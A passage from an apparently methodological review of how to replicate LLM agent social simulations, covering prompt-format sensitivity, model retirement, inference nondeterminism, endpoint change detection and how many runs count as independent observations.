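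In GPT-5.2, the persona format mattered far more than any of the three settings. The model's agents chose the same type of action (such as a reply or a repost) in 99.7% of matched decisions under the two formats, but the same target in only 55.1%. The 55.1% figure overstates the effect of the format because it counts decisions without a target as disagreements. It also lacks a baseline, since two runs with identical prompts would disagree on some targets by chance. The prose format also changed the share of interactions with other stance groups, raising it by 5.2 points in GPT-5.2 and lowering it by 7.4 points in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is firmer evidence of an effect.

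Besides feed size, the two papers disagree about activation probability, which had no significant effect on GPT-5.2 in the position paper. One reason may be that the empirical paper's test compares runs that share a seed, which removes some of the random variation and can reveal smaller effects.

Ye and colleagues also rewired the network so that linked agents started out slightly more alike in stance (higher homophily), while keeping each agent's number of links. Final assortativity was 0.142 at low homophily, 0.247 at medium and 0.287 at high. The share of interactions within a stance group was 0.462, 0.542 and 0.538, respectively. They consider an echo chamber to appear when this share passes 0.5.

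That threshold suits two groups of equal size, but the simulation has three: against, neutral and in favour. Assortativity *r* relates the observed within-group share *H* to the share *e* expected under random mixing:

*r* = (*H* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), so *e* = (*H* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If both measures use the same three groups, the averages give an *e* of about 0.37, 0.39 and 0.35. Even the low-homophily network, at 0.462, had more within-group interaction than random mixing would produce. So whether an echo chamber "appears" between the low and medium conditions depends on whether the criterion is that most interaction is within groups or that there is more of it than expected by chance.

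In a last test, Ye and colleagues changed which agents held the best-connected positions. The within-group share ranged from 0.690 when opponents of regulation held those positions to 0.759 when supporters did. Assortativity did not differ significantly. These shares are all well above the 0.542 from the earlier network, although both tests used medium homophily and the same distribution of links. Unless the two tests grouped stances differently, the particular network affected the share more than which agents held its central positions.

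### Comparison with a known process

These experiments can show that two prompts give different results, but not which result is closer to what the researcher intended. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, addressed that earlier by giving agents a task with a known answer. Their reference was the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion change, in which an agent adopts the average opinion of those neighbours whose views are close enough to its own:

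*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = average of *x*ⱼ(*t*) over all neighbours *j* with |*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)| ≤ ε.

Agents based on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 discussed a free market versus a planned economy. Code turned each numerical opinion into a phrase such as "slightly in favor of", and the model wrote a post expressing it. Another agent read its neighbours' posts and wrote an updated opinion, which a separate "decoding prompt" converted back into a number. Ju and colleagues then compared this number with the one from the formula.

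The tests ran Llama 2 in four settings with 20 agents each. With the original prompts, the model put the updated opinion on the wrong side in 9% to 16% of cases. The error rate rose to 18% to 44% with a reworded decoding prompt, and to 48% to 58% with a version that asked for direction and strength in a single step. The often-cited increase from 11.8% to 44.0% with the rewording and 49.3% with the single-step version comes from the setting in which every agent was linked to every other. In another setting, the rewording raised errors only from 15.5% to 18.4%, well within the reported uncertainty.

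The example prompts in the appendix differ in meaning, although Ju and colleagues call the prompts semantically identical. The original is a yes-or-no question about whether a text's author supports a given system. The reworded version is a choice between two systems, so there is no accurate answer for an author who supports neither. Both variants also changed only the prompt used to identify opinions in the agents' text, not the agents' own instructions. The resulting errors are therefore measurement errors and do not show that the agents formed different opinions.

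A third variant removed line breaks and apostrophes from every prompt. With Llama 3, the average distance from the formula was 2.1 points under one version and 1.2 under the other, on a scale from −5 to 5. The models are old, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to those in current models. The method is still useful when a researcher can write the intended behaviour as a formula.

### Changes of design and changes of representation

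Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which classifies the changes a robustness check might make. It distinguishes design changes, which alter the simulated system (for instance, by giving agents longer memories), from representation changes, which alter only how the prompt describes that system.

| Type of change | Level | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
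| Design | Agent (micro) | Model and sampling settings; goals and traits; beliefs and reasoning; memory length and retrieval |
| Design | Interaction (meso) | Who acts when, and with which actions; interventions such as a moderator |
| Design | System (macro) | Network, feed and rules; number and mix of agents |
| Representation | – | Format; order and placement of instructions; wording and labels; presentation of the history; order in which matched interactions appear |

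The two halves of the taxonomy overlap because both include turn order and the number of past turns an agent sees as examples. TRAILS also leaves out measurement, and its examples do not include retries or the default action after a failed parse. A replicator should add these from the checklist for a model call.

A second distinction is whether a choice is context-relevant, which Ye and colleagues define as corresponding to something meaningful in the human or theoretical situation under study. Homophily is relevant to echo chambers, so an effect of homophily shows where a claim applies. The layout of a persona corresponds to nothing in a human game, so an effect of layout means the result depends on the implementation. Both representation changes and design changes can be relevant or irrelevant. For example, Ye and colleagues classify the framing of the game, a representation change, as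 relevant, and activation probability, a design change, as irrelevant.

### The audit card and the strength of the claim

The Social Simulation Audit Card turns the taxonomy into five steps. Researchers first state the claim and the property that must hold despite changes to the simulation. They then list possible changes and mark each as context-relevant or not. Before they see results, they register the variants, models, number of runs and criterion. After the runs, they report the size and uncertainty of each effect. Finally, they label the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive within the conditions tested.

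Under the card, the claim "agents cooperate stably" counts as implementation-sensitive for GPT-5.2 because it depends on the persona format. "An echo chamber forms" counts as scope-limited because it depends on homophily. The small effects of the history format get no verdict because nobody had set a tolerance for them. Ye and colleagues say they did not preregister these audits and warn that a non-significant effect does not establish robustness.

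How much checking a study needs depends on its claim. An exploratory claim, such as "this pattern can occur", should at least hold under changes of prompt, seed and model. A claim about mechanism, or why something happens, also needs checks of the agents' design and memory, the interaction rules, the environment and the measurement. Claims about policies or interventions need the strongest evidence, because readers may take a simulated effect for a forecast. The requirement is higher still for open-ended simulations and high-stakes subjects. This ranking doesn't specify how many variants each type of claim needs.

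Some critics think simulations should be used only to generate hypotheses, because agents are not people. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies, so those uses need a standard now. They accept that even a claim that passes every check is weaker evidence than a study of human participants.

### Choosing the variants

The wording and format choices to test come from the replicator's list of guesses. A choice should be tested if a competent person working from the published description could have made it differently. If the paper or its supplement specifies the choice, any other choice is an error, as with the naming-game prompt that addressed the agent as a player.

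For each candidate, the replicator should write the versions side by side and note every difference in wording, labels and information. Someone who has not seen the results can then judge whether the versions are equivalent. This check would have caught the missing third answer in the reworded prompt from Ju and colleagues. Running the unchanged baseline again with new seeds also helps, because the gap between the two batches shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

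Varying one choice at a time requires fewer runs than testing every combination. The Prisoner's Dilemma had three personas, three sets of instructions and four history formats, which make 36 combinations, or 1,080 runs at 30 per condition. A baseline plus one change at a time takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8 conditions, or 240 runs.

Changing one choice at a time does not show how two choices act together. Ye and colleagues tested the moral instructions only with the paragraph persona. With the bulleted persona, where cooperation is much lower, the same instructions might have a far larger effect or none. The next step is therefore to test combinations of the choices that mattered. Combining three personas with three sets of instructions gives nine conditions. Five already exist, and the other four require 120 more runs. Estimating these combined effects needs a separate analysis, which a later section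 covers.

When the budget is limited, Ye and colleagues also recommend varying the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, trying several alternatives for each choice, and using several model families before writing about "LLM agents" in general.

### Many defensible versions of one study

In the social sciences, a multiverse analysis repeats a study under every combination of defensible decisions. A specification curve plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the decisions behind each one underneath. Readers can then see whether a published result is typical of the set or falls at one end.

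In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) studied silicon samples, which are model-generated answers that stand in for survey respondents' answers. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among many defensible methods, which can lead to very different results for the same question. Cummins varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt and how the prompt presented the questions, for a total of 252 configurations. Each configuration simulated the same 85 people answering two questionnaires.

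In the human data, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. Across the configurations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but raising its temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18 and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. Some of this spread reflects the small sample. When Cummins split the human respondents into halves, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24, about the same as the median error of the silicon samples (0.26).

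In a second study, Cummins re-examined a published result using 500 respondents. Argyle and colleagues had reported in 2023 that simulated answers to an American election survey reproduced the pattern of associations between the human answers, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two patterns. Cummins tried 66 configurations. The 53 that produced enough usable output gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have called the method a success or a failure depending on the configuration.

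The best configuration for one task was not the best for another. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information did best in the second study but ranked at the 27th percentile for the correlation in the first. Cummins therefore recommends choosing a configuration on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. When he did this, the best configuration's error rose from 0.003 to 0.381 in the first study. In the larger second study, the best configuration's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

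Cummins cautions against applying these results to simulations of interacting agents, where the relevant choices differ. Experiments by Ye and colleagues give separate evidence that configuration matters in those simulations too.

### Would enough variants break any result?

A researcher whose finding fails a robustness check could reasonably object that, if enough prompts are tested, one will appear to break the finding by chance. If a critic independently tests 20 variants of an entirely stable finding at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm correction that Ye and colleagues use limits this risk. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold.

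Researchers should fix the set of acceptable prompt variants before the runs start. No correction helps against a critic who keeps inventing stranger prompts until one changes the outcome, or against an author who tests only prompts unlikely to change it. Cummins recommends preregistering the set, and the audit card includes the same step. Researchers should also register what counts as failure. For example, a claim that agents cooperate in most rounds still holds if cooperation falls from 98% to 90%, but not if it falls to 23%.

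People can still disagree about which variations belong in the range. Asking a critic of the finding to help choose them makes it harder for either side to reject the outcome later. There is little to dispute in the persona case, because a bulleted list is an ordinary way to write a prompt.

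## Choosing the model when the original has been updated or retired

A replicator may recover every prompt and setting and still be unable to repeat a study because the model is no longer available. Most researchers use models through an API, which lets a program send prompts to a provider's servers and receive replies. The provider decides what runs under each model name and for how long.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and all requests to the model fail once it is retired. Cloud platforms that offer the same model may have different dates. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a software company's notice to its customers, listed Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as unavailable on Anthropic's API from that day. Anthropic tentatively lists several current models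 for retirement no earlier than June or September 2027. The company acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and hopes to offer old models again one day, but neither helps someone who wants to repeat a study now.

Many journals take longer than sixty days to review a paper, so a model can be retired before the study that used it is published. Anthropic also retires API parameters, which can make the original settings unavailable. Rules differ by provider, so a replicator should check the dates for the particular model and platform before planning any runs.

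### Five choices, from most to least faithful

A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider does not change. Open weights are weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

| Model used in the replication | If the result recurs | If the result does not recur |
|---|---|---|
| Same snapshot from the same provider | It holds for the system in the original study | Chance, an error in the rebuild or a change in how the provider runs the model could explain the failure |
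| Same open weights, run locally at the same numerical precision | It holds for those weights, and others can check it later | Chance, the rebuild or different inference software could explain the failure |
| Same name, with unknown updates | It holds for whatever the provider now serves under that name | An update could also explain the failure, and outsiders may be unable to check |
| A successor from the same provider | It extends to a newer model | The claim about the old model remains untested, but a claim about models in general becomes narrower |
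| A model from another family | It does not depend on one developer's training | As with a successor, the failure limits only the general claim |

If the original researchers ran open weights on their own machines, the top two rows swap order, because a local run is then the closest repetition and a hosted copy of the same weights is also affected by the provider's choices.

Suppose a study reported that agents based on an old model cooperated in 90% of rounds, but agents based on its successor cooperate in 40%. The reported finding could still be true of the old model, but the new result is a counterexample to the general claim that language-model agents cooperate. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) makes portability across models one of its minimum criteria even for exploratory simulations, so by that standard the original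 result would fail as a general finding.

Reproducing the published figure on a successor model is weak evidence that the prompt was rebuilt faithfully, because two differences can cancel. The rebuilt prompt might contain a mistake that lowers cooperation, while the new model happens to cooperate more. A provider's recommended replacement doesn't settle which model to use either. Make's notice pairs Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this is advice for keeping software running and includes no claim that the two would play a game alike.

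### What "the same model" can hide

Some model names do not refer to a fixed version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that OpenAI's API offers both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-chat-latest, and that the model behind a "latest" name changes without notice. They ask researchers to report the exact version and the date of access. Downes and colleagues add to their checklist the endpoint, the numerical precision and the system fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. None of the 28 studies they reviewed reported a fingerprint.

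Two models can also share a family name but differ in training. Developers first train a model to continue text from a large collection, then usually train it to follow instructions, using example tasks and sometimes human ratings of its replies. A pretrained-only model has had only the first stage, and developers who release open weights often publish both versions. Given the rules of a game and the question "What do you choose?", an instruction-trained model will normally answer. A pretrained-only model may answer too, but it may also continue with another question or write both players' moves as if completing a transcript. The scaffold would need a different prompt and parser for a pretrained-only model.

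A pretrained-only model and its instruction-trained version may differ in how varied their agents are. Taillandier and colleagues raise the possibility that the later training pulls different personas towards socially acceptable answers, and say researchers should test this directly. If a study used a pretrained-only model, another developer's pretrained-only model could therefore be a closer substitute than an instruction-trained successor under the same brand name.

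A single snapshot can also behave differently depending on its reasoning settings. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user or the provider sets how much they write. An agent that must name its move at once is in a different experimental condition from one that first works through the payoffs. The original paper may not mention the setting because the researchers left it at the default, which the provider may since have changed.

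Hidden instructions matter most for studies run through a chat website. The site usually puts the company's instructions before the user's text, and these can specify a tone, the date or topics to avoid. A replicator who sends the published prompt through the API under the same model name omits these instructions, and the API may add other hidden ones. The best available remedy is to access the model the same way the original study did and record that method.

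### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

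All 1,000 replies agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The model then generated the rest of each reply from text that included that wording.

The variation starts with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model's token probabilities come from very long sums of this kind.

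Thinking Machines Lab found that the probabilities a model calculates for the same prompt usually vary because the server processes it alongside different requests. To save time, a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The probabilities therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks higher. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that the calculations for a token give exactly the same numbers when the server processes exactly the same set of requests.

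Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies, and the improved repeatable version took 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used open-source inference engine adopted the approach. Both solutions require control of the server, and a different graphics processor or library version can still change the computed values.

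Results from commercial endpoints can also vary because requests are routed to different hardware. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on several kinds of chips, which may round numbers differently.

Lowering the temperature to zero is therefore a poor way to make a simulation repeatable. It changes the original experimental condition, and runs on a shared server will still diverge.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

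An endpoint can also change when nobody has decided to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that affected the company's models in August and early September 2025 (summarised in InfoQ, 2025).

| Fault | Models and extent |
|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for prompts of a different length | Claude Sonnet 4; 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
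| A wrong configuration caused errors while the model was generating tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August; Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug interfered with the step that finds the most probable tokens | Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure alone. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that engineers had found the causes, and adds Opus 3 to the models affected by the compiler bug. Outsiders have only the company's account. If it is right, a researcher who specified the correct snapshot and settings in those weeks could still have collected replies that the snapshot would not normally give.

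How the routing fault would have affected a simulation depends on whether each call was routed independently. If each of the 20 calls in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma had an independent 16% chance of reaching the wrong server, 97% of runs would have included at least one such call (1 − 0.84²⁰). But Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server. If the calls of one run counted as follow-ups, about 16% of runs would have been affected nearly throughout and the others hardly at all. A researcher would then have seen strange behaviour in a minority of runs and might have mistaken it for a property of the model.

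The share of requests affected by the routing fault also depended on the platform, and was less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Researchers should therefore log the platform and time of every call. Alternating the conditions during data collection, rather than finishing one before starting the next, keeps a temporary fault from looking like a difference between the conditions.

### Repeating the same task month after month

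Barrie, Palmer and Spirling re-ran their labelling tasks over several months. They also repeated a task many times and averaged the answers, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that there was substantial variation here too.

Combining the two designs helps distinguish random variation from a change in the system behind the endpoint. If the monthly averages differ by more than the variation within a month can explain, the system has probably changed.

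Only the locally installed Llama varied less than the study's human coders, who were crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this comparison is uneven because it sets several models against a single pool of people. A fair comparison would use several pools, such as a new group of three research assistants each month, and nobody knows whether human coding would then look as steady.

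This is a good objection to the claim that people are more stable coders than language models. It is a weaker objection to the warning about proprietary models, which is based on how much those models' own answers varied. Anyone replicating a study faces that variation regardless of how a second pool of crowd workers would have answered.

### Testing whether an endpoint serves the expected model

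*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether an endpoint serves the same model as a trusted reference. The researcher sends the same prompts with the same settings to both, then tests whether the two sets of replies could come from one distribution. The reference can be the published weights running on the researcher's own machine, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Asking the model for its name is not a reliable test, because the answer is also generated text and may be wrong.

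The test needs a measure of similarity between two replies, *k*. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. If *y* and *y*′ are two reference replies to a prompt, and *z* and *z*′ two endpoint replies to it, the statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average *k*(*y*, *y*′) + average *k*(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average *k*(*y*, *z*),

averaged over the prompts. It is zero if replies from different sources resemble each other as much as replies from the same source do.

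For example, in a naming game where each reply is a single token, the reference might return M 80% of the time and Q 20%, while the endpoint returns M 40% and Q 60%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two endpoint replies match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and a reference reply matches an endpoint reply with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32.

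In a finite sample, the MMD is rarely exactly zero even if nothing has changed. To get a p-value, the researcher can pool the two sets of replies to each prompt, divide them at random into two new groups and recompute the MMD, then repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the observed one.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on changes they had made themselves. These included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and watermarking, which leaves a statistical trace in the text. The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With ten replies per prompt from each source, the test detected the changes with a median power of 77.4%, though it was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It detected swaps to a different model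 more easily, catching all of them in the trials except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that Together AI did not see the results before publication.

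*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more sceptical. In its experiments, the test usually detected quantization of smaller models only about 5% of the time, which is roughly how often a test at the 5% level flags identical models. Copies of one model also gave quite different replies under different inference software, which the paper counts as a source of false positives. It would be unfair to accuse a provider of swapping models on that evidence, but it is still useful to a replicator, who wants to know whether the replies have changed, whatever the cause.

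The test result can depend on the prompts. Fireworks AI's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed the test with the Wikipedia fragments but failed with coding problems and with general instructions. A replicator should therefore use prompts from the simulation itself. If the original team saved its logs, the opening prompt is especially useful because it is often the same in every run, in which case 30 runs supply 30 reference replies. Later prompts contain different histories, so each may have only one reply.

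A failed test does not mean the study's outcome will change. On coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Comparing parsed actions, such as the share of cooperative first moves, tests the study's claim more directly but misses changes elsewhere in the text. With closed models, the approach depends on old samples because there are no published weights to compare against.

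### Monitoring an endpoint during a study

A long study needs repeated checks for model changes, which cheaper methods make practical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that records the probabilities an endpoint returns for a single token. It puts the cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The study checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details of the suspected changes, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

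Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights does not keep a hosted service stable. This count doesn't establish that open-weight endpoints change more often than others, because that depends on how many of the 189 endpoints served open-weight models.

Many endpoints do not report token probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes searching for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can greatly alter how often each token appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints, which avoids a separate search for each. In a simulation study, sending a short fixed set of prompts before, during and after data collection would reveal many unannounced changes.

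### Bridging runs

After a model's retirement is announced, the model and its successor are both available for a period. Researchers can use this period for bridging runs, in which they run the two models side by side with the same full prompts, scaffold and settings. Alternating between the models hour by hour exposes both to similar server loads and to some of the same faults.

Suppose the original study reported 80% cooperation. If the old model now gives 78% and the successor 50%, with enough runs to rule out chance, the rebuild appears sound and the models differ. If both give 50%, the old model no longer gives the published result either, so the replicator should look for the cause in the rebuild, the endpoint or chance in the original runs. Without the bridging runs on the old model, the replicator would probably have blamed the successor.

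The measured gap of 28 points may be larger or smaller with another prompt, because models differ in how strongly they react to wording. A later researcher therefore cannot add 28 points to every result from the successor, and bridging runs should cover every condition that the later work will compare. The team should also save the old model's complete replies, including repeated replies to the same prompts, because these will be the only reference sample left after the model is retired.

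### Open weights or the models people use

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running open-weight models on their own hardware. They can keep the exact files, fix the software version and repeat the study years later. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling recommend open-weight models as the closest available option to true replication. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera go further and build their method around such models. They report that renting a suitable processor for the models they tested often costs between $0.50 and $1.50 an hour. Models with 70 billion or more weights are harder and more expensive to run locally, and Gao and colleagues note that most users of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 have to rely on a hosted service. Researchers who use a hosted copy again can't be certain what the provider is running.

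Whether to use a commercial model depends on the claim being tested. A study of how the assistants that millions of people use would behave in a negotiation has to test those assistants. An open-weight substitute would come from another model family, which is the least suitable kind of replacement. If the claim is about a mechanism, such as whether a convention can form among agents with no initial preference, the study doesn't need a particular product, and an open-weight model is the better choice.

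A study of a commercial model can also include an open-weight model at a fixed version, with its files and software archived. If the effect appears in both, later researchers will still be able to study it in the open-weight model. If it appears only in the commercial model, the paper should limit its claim to the snapshot tested and publish the complete logs, because nobody outside the company will be able to collect new data from that snapshot once it is retired.

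## Deciding how many runs are needed and what counts as one observation

The number of runs a replicator needs depends on the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one independent observation. Thirty runs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents contain 600 decisions, but for a comparison between two prompts they usually count as 30 observations.

### Why the run is usually the unit

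Two observations are independent if, within one condition, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Decisions in the same run are rarely independent, because earlier decisions appear in later prompts and all the agents share one starting state.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a simulated communications network that carries a million data packets in one run. The packets all share the same network layout and random seed, so together they count as one observation. Treating them as a million observations is called pseudoreplication, and it makes confidence intervals far too narrow. The guide recommends summarising each run by one number and doing all the statistics on those numbers. For a game, that number could be the run's cooperation rate.

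The unit of observation depends on how the researcher assigns the conditions. If every agent in a run has the bulleted persona, testing a paragraph persona requires another run, so each run is one observation. If half the agents in each run get one kind of feed and half get another, the researcher can record the difference between the halves as one observation per run. Even then, agents in one half may react to posts from the other, which makes the effect of the feed harder to measure. In the snow-shovel survey by Horton and colleagues, each agent answered alone, so 100 answers were 100 observations.

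Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction affects copies of one model. Eight copies, in two groups with different private briefs, talked in pairs about a budget for 30 rounds and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same briefs but never talked. Copies that wrote alone for just as long showed about three quarters of this extra shift, and chance could explain the rest. Much of the change may therefore come from having a long history in the prompt rather than from contact with other agents.

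The direct evidence that agents are dependent is how closely agents from the same run resemble each other. An average change does not show dependence, because eight agents could all change without influencing one another.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures that resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between runs. At ρ = 0, agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. With *m* agents per run, the design effect is

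1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information. For 10 runs of 10 agents with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and 100 / 5.5 is about 18. A researcher who treats the 100 agents as independent will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. Adding agents to each run hardly helps, because ten runs can never provide more information than 10 / ρ = 20 independent agents, however many agents each run contains. Ten more runs of the same size would raise the figure from about 18 to about 36.

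The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. In four groups of runs, Zheng and colleagues estimated ρ at between −0.079 and 0.129 for the changes in questionnaire answers. A negative estimate means that agents in the same run differed slightly more than agents from different runs. The highest estimate gave a design effect of 1.91, so eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones. In the naming game, by contrast, all 24 agents choose the same name once a convention has formed, so ρ for the final choice is 1 and the whole group counts as one observation.

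A replicator can estimate ρ from earlier runs of equal size. If *W* is the average variance among agents within a run, and *B* is *m* times the variance of the run averages, the estimate is (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*). Knowing ρ helps the replicator decide whether to pay for larger runs or more of them, even if the analysis uses one number per run and so doesn't need ρ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on school maths problems that software had generated from templates. Across repeated draws of a 100-problem test, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. From a pilot estimate of ρ = 0.74, the formula predicted a 2.77-fold increase, but the increase on fresh problems was 3.52-fold. The 100-template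 test used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores vary unusually little. A version of the formula that allows for this predicted a 3.49-fold increase. The simple formula suits repeated runs because random seeds are practically unlimited, but a study that uses eight of ten available scenarios needs the fuller version.

### What repeated runs of one prompt leave unmeasured

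The results of a simulation study can vary for at least five reasons, and repeating one prompt captures only some of them.

| Source of variation | What differs | Do repeated runs of one prompt measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model's random draws | Yes |
| Starting state | The network, first speaker or initial opinions | Only if each run starts from a new state |
| Scenario | The story, topic or payoffs | No |
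| Prompt wording | Wording and format with the same intended meaning | No |
| Day of access | Updates, server load and faults | Only if the runs cover several days |

Ye and colleagues found a 76-point gap in cooperation rate between two persona formats. If they had tested only one format, 300 runs would have estimated its rate very precisely without revealing the gap.

Suppose a study uses *P* prompts and makes *R* runs with each. If σ_b² is the variance between prompts and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same prompt, the variance of the overall average is

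σ_b² / *P* + σ_w² / (*PR*).

Running the same prompts more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, not the error from variation between prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 percentage points between prompts and 20 between runs of the same prompt. With one prompt and 30 runs, the standard error is √(225 + 400/30), or 15.4 points. A researcher who considered only the variation between runs would calculate 3.7 points. If the same 30 runs are split evenly across five prompts, the standard error falls to √(225/5 + 400/30), or 7.6 points.

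The smaller figure of 3.7 is correct for a claim about that one prompt. Many claims in published papers are about what agents do in general, and for those the variance between prompts matters.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to testing language models, calculates how much repeated answers reduce the variance of a test score. In a hypothetical test with question difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, having the model answer each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half. More repeats can cut it by at most two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

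Repeating runs can add little precision in real tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have reduced the variance by a factor of only 1.34 and narrowed the confidence interval by 14%. About 80% of the problems had the same result on all five attempts. Treating each model's 495 attempts as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone. These figures apply to single answers at a temperature of 0.3. Long interactions probably vary more between runs, which would make repeats more useful.

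Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make runs look more consistent. Suppose the probability that a model answers "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This removes the random variation within each question but increases the variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

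### Confidence intervals for a proportion

If *k* of *n* runs have a given outcome, the observed proportion is *p* = *k*/*n*, and the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends standard errors of this kind for tests with many questions, but simulation studies often have only 20 or 30 runs. In the re-implemented naming game, all 20 groups settled on M when the prompt addressed the agent as a player. For this result, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though a 21st run could end differently.

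Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail by generating artificial test results from known success rates. With 100 observations, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

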